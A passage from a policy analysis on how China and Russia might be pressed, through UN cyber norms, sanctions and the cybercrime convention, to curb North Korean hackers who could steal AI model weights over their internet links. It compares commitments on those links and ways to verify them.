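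Closer ties could give China more influence over the hackers. Lim Soo-ho, an analyst at a South Korean government think tank, told the Associated Press that Kim has drawn nearer to Beijing partly because he can't be sure Russia will need him after the war in Ukraine. In the payoff example, China's main difficulty is that Russia gains a point by taking over the traffic. If Moscow came to value Kim's gratitude less, it would gain less from the traffic, and China and Russia could reach an agreement more easily. Their leaders also have occasions to discuss one, such as the recent summit of China, Russia and the United States in Shenzhen, which Kim praised in Beijing.

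Beijing would still have to want such an agreement. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, an American research institute, told the Associated Press that the "real test" of the new friendship would be whether China offers the kinds of economic cooperation that UN sanctions restrict. If China is willing to ease economic pressure, the most painful kind it puts on North Korea, it is unlikely to start using the internet link, a much weaker form of pressure, to help American AI companies.

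## What existing rules ask of China and Russia, and what an AI agreement could add

China and Russia have already accepted a standard that a new request about North Korean hackers could rely on. In 2015, experts from twenty governments, including those of China, Russia and the United States, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behavior online. Under one of them, norm 13(c), a state should not "knowingly allow" anyone to use information and communications technologies to break international law from its territory. The UN General Assembly adopted the experts' recommendations late that year, about a year after Washington asked Beijing to act over the Sony hack.

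In 2021 a working group open to all UN members reaffirmed the experts' results, according to Digital Watch's *OEWG 2019-2021 final substantive report*. A new group of experts also wrote guidance on each norm, which the United Nations published the same year. For norm 13(c), it comes to roughly this:

1. The victim's government notifies the state that the activity is coming from.
2. That state acknowledges the notice, which doesn't mean that it agrees with it.
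3. It makes every reasonable effort to help establish whether a wrongful act has taken place.
4. It takes reasonable steps within its capacity to end the activity, by proportionate means.
5. If it lacks the capacity, it can ask other states or private companies for help.

Suppose an AI laboratory traces an intruder to one of the TransTeleCom addresses registered in Khasan, near the North Korean border, and the United States notifies Russia. Russia should then ask TransTeleCom who rents the address and stop that customer. The guidance doesn't suggest that Russia should take North Korea off the internet, which would hardly be proportionate when the problem is one customer. A state also isn't responsible for an attack merely because the attack came from its territory or because it received a notice.

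### Would stealing weights be a wrongful act?

Norm 13(c) covers only acts that break international law, and many lawyers think spying by itself does not break it. A government that did not want to act could therefore say that copying a company's files is ordinary espionage.

China would find this awkward to argue. In a paper on sovereignty in cyberspace, it says that no state may use computers to spy on another, and gives the theft of important data as an example. It also lists "due diligence", the legal principle behind norm 13(c), among the obligations of states. China's version is broader than the UN's in two ways. It covers any online activity that undermines another state's security or interests, even if the activity is lawful, and it applies to ICT facilities under a government's control as well as to its territory. Those facilities would seem to include equipment belonging to China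 Unicom, a state-owned company.

*Due diligence in cyberspace* (Kastelic 2021), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the Netherlands and several other countries think the due diligence principle applies only when the harm is serious enough. Physical damage, injuries and attacks on critical infrastructure are the clearest cases. Copying a model's weights damages nothing at the time, so the argument that the principle covers such a theft would have to rest on what the thief might do with the model later.

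Kastelic points out that it is unclear how the norm applies to independent criminals, because strictly speaking only a state can commit an internationally wrongful act. This problem does not arise for the many North Korean hackers run by the Reconnaissance General Bureau, which is part of the state.

### What a government has to know

New Zealand reads "knowingly" narrowly, so that a state has to act only on an attack it actually knows about. Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Romania and Switzerland also count what a state *should* have known. Kastelic writes that judging this would involve looking at whether the state could detect the activity, whether doing so was technically feasible, and how it had monitored its networks in the past. China and Russia both monitor their domestic internet closely, so neither would appear unable to detect such activity under that test.

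The wider reading comes partly from the Corfu Channel case, which arose after two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in 1946. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949 because it must have known about the mines and hadn't warned the ships, although the court never established who laid them. The ruling helps the argument that a carrier's government should warn a laboratory during a break-in. But the mines killed sailors, and Kastelic points out that the court was ruling on a very particular situation. The 2021 guidance also says states aren't expected to monitor all online activity in their territory.

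A formal notice avoids most of this problem. Once the United States has sent Russia an IP address, a time and the evidence, Russia knows about the accusation, whatever it was monitoring before. Published research should have a similar effect, but a government can ignore a company's report more easily than a diplomatic note. The Sky Freight IP addresses in Khasan stayed in use after researchers published them, but it isn't known whether any government formally asked Russia to deal with them.

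### A state that only carries the traffic

When a hacker in Pyongyang connects through China Unicom, the attack starts in North Korea and only passes through China. The 2021 guidance also covers this case, because it applies to acts "emanating from or transiting through" a state's territory. France had taken this position earlier. Australia's similar position refers to acts "originating from or routed through" a territory, according to CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, an entry in a legal reference work from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre.

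The guidance is less clear about how a transit state would find out about the activity. Under it, the victim should notify the state the activity is coming from, which in this example is North Korea. It doesn't mention the states in between. The United States could also write to Beijing, but Beijing could answer that the procedure doesn't require it to act.

Kastelic has two doubts about extending the norm to transit states. A transit state may carry too little of an attack to recognise it, and stopping that part may achieve little. When attackers flooded Estonia's networks in 2007, the traffic came from 178 countries, and no single country could have done much about it.

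Neither doubt applies very well to North Korea's links. Star JV has only 1,024 addresses, and China Unicom and TransTeleCom each carry all the traffic on their own link to them. A carrier that received a notice about one address could find that address's traffic at once. Confirming the accusation would be harder, because the traffic is encrypted and goes to a VPN, and the carrier might need the VPN company's help.

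### What China and Russia say about the norm

Neither government rejects norm 13(c), but both prefer to discuss other rules. Russia (2024) told a UN working group that the only way to fill the gaps in international law was to write new norms, ideally in a universal, legally binding agreement. The Russian Mission to the UN has also called it "premature" to check whether states comply with the voluntary norms while no binding agreements exist. It has proposed another norm against unsubstantiated accusations of hacking, especially those made to justify sanctions. The 2021 guidance already says that the facts behind an accusation should be substantiated, so a well-documented notice would meet at least part of this objection.

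Russia also strongly supports a list of official contacts that UN members agreed on in July 2023 for quickly alerting each other to cyberattacks. At the first full session of the UN's new permanent forum on the subject, in July 2026, the Russian delegation again pressed for binding agreements and improvements to the list, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian information security association. The United States could use the list to send a notice about a Khasan address, and Russia would find it hard to call this the wrong channel.

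Ukraine did raise the norm against Russia at that session. According to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript, it said that ransomware groups were operating from Russian territory in a permissive environment. Russia replied that Ukraine was itself a haven for hackers and fraudsters, and that no country had violated the norms more brazenly. That accusation is hard to reconcile with Russia's view that it is too early to judge compliance.

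China used the same debate to ask for new norms, starting with AI's effect on cybersecurity, and for safeguards around the most advanced models. A day later, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), which calls for worldwide standards for testing the risks of large models. The paper does not mention a state's duty to control what happens on its territory. It objects to "small-circle governance", which presumably includes arrangements like the eleven-state Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team.

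China's earlier sovereignty paper also says that states should not use their technological, economic or political power to block important network resources unfairly. China probably had American restrictions in mind, but North Korea could cite this principle to China as an argument against closing the links.

### Whether the duty is binding

If norm 13(c) is only voluntary, a state that ignores it faces no legal consequences. Other governments can criticise that state or respond with retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats). If the same duty is also part of customary international law, a state that does nothing after being notified itself breaks the law. The victim could then demand compensation and might be entitled to take countermeasures that would otherwise be unlawful.

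Governments disagree about whether the duty is binding. CCDCOE lists a dozen states that consider it binding, including Australia, France, Germany and Japan. Britain and New Zealand were not convinced when Kastelic wrote. Even if it is binding, a state only has to make a proper effort to stop an attack, not succeed. CSIS's *Hidden Enablers*, an American think tank's commentary on how North Korean hackers use other countries, calls the UN's norms politically binding and complains that governments have very rarely been held to account for violating them.

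At the July session, Japan and the European Union treated due diligence as existing law. Switzerland, speaking for 33 states that did not include China or Russia, asked for structured talks on it, according to the United Nations transcript of the following day. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* points out that the new forum works by consensus, which gives every member a near-veto. The forum is therefore unlikely to settle the question soon.

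This dispute matters less than it seems because China's own paper describes due diligence as an obligation. A government that wants Beijing to act could quote that paper without first winning an argument about customary law.

### Do UN sanctions already forbid the links?

Security Council resolutions are binding, so a Council ban on selling North Korea internet access would be stronger than anything in the norms. No resolution explicitly bans such sales, but two provisions come close.

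Resolution 2375, which the UN Security Council adopted on September 11, 2017, bans joint ventures and "cooperative entities" with North Koreans and gave states 120 days to close existing ones. Selling transit to Star JV doesn't obviously fall under the ban, because a carrier that bills a customer for carrying its traffic is a supplier rather than a partner. The ban bears more directly on Star JV itself, which began as a venture with the Thai firm Loxley Pacific, and would apply to any stake a foreign partner still holds. It might also apply to TransTeleCom's work with InvestStroyTrest on North Korea's internet service if that involved a joint business with Korea Posts, but too little is known about the contracts to tell.

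The Council's sanctions committee can exempt a venture from the resolution by approving it in advance, particularly if it is a non-commercial public utility project that makes no profit. Russia and China might describe a national internet link that way, though the description fits poorly if the carrier charges for its service. The resolution also exempts a Russian–North Korean port and rail project that uses the line through Khasan, but only for exporting Russian coal. That exemption does not cover a fibre cable beside the same track.

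TransTeleCom registered the first of its KPOST blocks on September 12, 2017, the day after the Council adopted the resolution. Russia had voted for the resolution and so must have known about it, though the timing may be a coincidence.

The second provision, the asset freeze, requires states to keep their nationals from making funds or "economic resources" available to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, which has been on the UN's sanctions list since 2016. The Council defines economic resources as assets of any kind that could be used to obtain money, goods or services. An internet connection that hackers use to steal cryptocurrency arguably fits. But when the Council wanted its sanctions on al-Qaeda and the Taliban to cover internet hosting, it said so explicitly in a 2008 resolution, and it has not done the same for North Korea.

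The freeze is also a much stronger argument against serving particular customers than against the whole link, because Star JV serves universities, embassies and state media as well as spies. If TransTeleCom knew that a unit of the bureau was renting an address in Khasan, it would be hard to defend continuing to serve that unit. States have more discretion over other North Korean government bodies, because each state decides for itself whether a body such as Korea Posts is associated with the weapons programmes. There are exceptions for basic expenses, including public utility charges, and for purposes that the committee approves.

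The sanctions are far clearer on workers than on internet links, whose legality can be argued either way. Resolution 2375 bars states from giving North Koreans work permits, and Resolution 2397 required states to send home all North Koreans earning money in their territory by December 2019, as the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team sets out. China and Russia were both still hosting North Korean IT workers in early 2025, and the dormitory in Dandong would be hard to defend legally.

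### The UN cybercrime convention

UN members agreed on the text of a Convention against Cybercrime in 2024. CSIS explains that parties must ensure that companies under their jurisdiction can preserve electronic evidence, and must respond, under certain conditions, to another party's request for it. Norm 13(c) contains no requirements this specific. If the convention applied between the victim's country and Russia, the victim's government could ask Moscow to stop TransTeleCom from deleting its records of a Khasan address, and then request those records.

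The convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. China and Russia signed it, but the United States did not sign at the ceremony. The convention takes effect only after 40 states have ratified it, and it then binds only the states that ratified it. An American laboratory would gain little from it unless the United States joined too, and even then China or Russia could refuse a request it considered harmful to its sovereignty or security.

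Still, China and Russia would find this convention harder to dismiss than most Western proposals. In *Back to the territorial state*, Sukumar and Basu describe how the two governments used the negotiations to seek a greater role for the territorial state in governing the internet. A state that claims more authority over the networks on its territory has less excuse for saying it can't find out what a carrier's customer was doing.

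The convention would help mainly after a theft, because it sets up cooperation between investigators, who work in weeks.

### Proposals about AI

The 2026 proposals closest to a rule on stolen models cover the models and the companies that make them, not the networks a thief would use. China's proposals are the broadest. In May its Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported adding AI's effect on cybersecurity to the agenda of one of the UN forum's working groups, which were due to meet in December. Its July proposals on safeguards and testing standards could make a dangerous model harder to misuse, but they do not mention weights, carriers or hackers working from third countries.

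Recorded Future's proposal targets North Korea directly. After the unauthorised access to Claude Mythos in April, it argued that the Monitoring Team should treat access to AI capabilities as a sanctions matter, much as governments control exports of chips and missile technology. It didn't discuss carriers either. The idea has some merit, since it would give the team a reason to record attempts to steal weights alongside cryptocurrency thefts. But the team can only report, and China and Russia could veto any binding UN measure.

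An existing norm may be a better place to start. Under norm 13(i), states should try to prevent the spread of malicious ICT tools and techniques. A general-purpose model isn't a malicious tool, but a stolen copy without safeguards, held by a hacking unit, comes close to one. The Chinese and Russian governments, which are asking for new rules on AI, could state that the norm covers such a copy without having to negotiate a new agreement.

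That would still leave open what a carrier should do. An agreement could specify this in a short clause that names transit states, sets a deadline for answering a notice, and requires carriers to preserve the relevant records in the meantime. China and Russia could agree to this without accepting an American accusation as true, because preserving records doesn't commit anyone to a conclusion.

### Four possible commitments on the links

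The table compares what China and Russia could promise to do with the links, and adds the removal of operators from their territory.

| Commitment | Effect on a theft of weights | Who else it would hurt | Whether outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on notified addresses | Could interrupt a break-in if the notice arrives before the copying | Anyone sharing the address | Partly |
| Keep and share logs after a theft | Can't undo it, but may identify the relay and help stop the next one | Embassies and residents, if the logs cover everyone | Partly |
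| Slow both links | Almost none | Nearly everyone online in North Korea | Hardly |
| Cut both links | Delays people working from North Korea | Everyone online there, and readers of state media abroad | Yes for public routes, no for private lines |
| Remove operators from China and Russia | Disrupts teams that a cut would miss | The workers, some of whom may fear returning | Partly |

Acting on notified addresses looks like the best of the four commitments on the links. It places little burden on China and Russia, follows the existing UN norm, and leaves embassies and ordinary users unaffected. Slowing the links is the weakest commitment, because a hacker can work over a slow connection. A joint cut is the easiest to verify but gives Beijing and Moscow the most trouble for the least benefit.

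Its main weakness is that somebody has to find the address first. A laboratory that sees only a relay in Singapore can't identify a customer in Khasan without help from the relay's owner and perhaps a VPN company. The hackers can also move to a new address once they lose one, but some evidently don't bother to move. One attack team kept the same Star JV address for years.

### Checking that they kept their word

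If both carriers dropped North Korea's routes, anyone could check in public BGP archives that all four prefixes stayed withdrawn. Outsiders couldn't see whether TransTeleCom had also shut off the North Korean customers on its own network, because its address blocks near the border also serve ordinary Russian companies. An inspector would need TransTeleCom's customer list to check. Filtering and monitoring wouldn't show up in the routing archives.

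Other evidence could help show whether a country has acted on the addresses it was notified about. Suppose the United States sends Russia five addresses. If the victims' logs and commercial traffic records still show them connecting to control servers two weeks later, Russia hasn't acted. If the connections have ended, Russia may have stopped the customer, or somebody may have warned the customer. Repeating this check over several cases would give a fair picture of whether Russia acts on notifications, particularly if the same operators kept appearing on new addresses from the same carrier.

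Logs are harder to trust, because a carrier could edit them before handing them over. Edits would be harder to hide if the carrier published a daily fingerprint of its records, a short number computed from the file that changes if the file does. If it published a separate fingerprint for each of Star JV's 1,024 addresses, it could later release the records of one address without exposing those of the embassies.

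A fingerprint doesn't show that the records were complete in the first place. Outsiders could test this by making ordinary connections to North Korean websites and checking later whether the logs include them. If a carrier left out 5 percent of all connections at random, the chance that 100 such tests would catch it is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

or more than 99 percent. A carrier that wanted to protect the hackers would leave out only theirs, though, and the tests would miss that. Investigators would have a better chance if they had records from the other end. If a relay in Singapore had logged a connection from a Star JV address at four in the morning and the carrier's file showed nothing, the carrier would have some explaining to do.

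### Removing the operators instead

By the Monitoring Team's estimates, China and Russia together hosted between 1,150 and 1,800 North Korean IT workers in early 2025, probably more than were working in North Korea itself. Sending them home would probably affect more people than cutting North Korea's internet links. They would also lose their Chinese and Russian internet connections and many of their contacts with local banks and accomplices. The estimates don't cover most of the elite hackers.

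The two measures would work better if China and Russia expelled the operators before cutting the links. If they cut the links first, operators in Pyongyang could join colleagues abroad. Expelling the operators first would leave more of the work dependent on North Korea's own connections, so notices about particular addresses would be more useful and a later cut would disrupt more of it.

Expelling workers can put them at risk in a way that blocking an internet address doesn't. Resolution 2397 exempts people whom international refugee and human rights law forbids a state to send back, and a worker who has tried to escape their minders may well qualify. Expulsions are also difficult to verify. The resolution required governments to report how many workers they had returned but provided for no inspectors, and the count may leave out workers on student visas.

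Beijing has moved some way in this direction by sending groups of workers home in 2024. Moscow appears to be going the other way. The Monitoring Team found that North Korea was planning to send 40,000 more labourers to Russia, including several delegations of IT workers.
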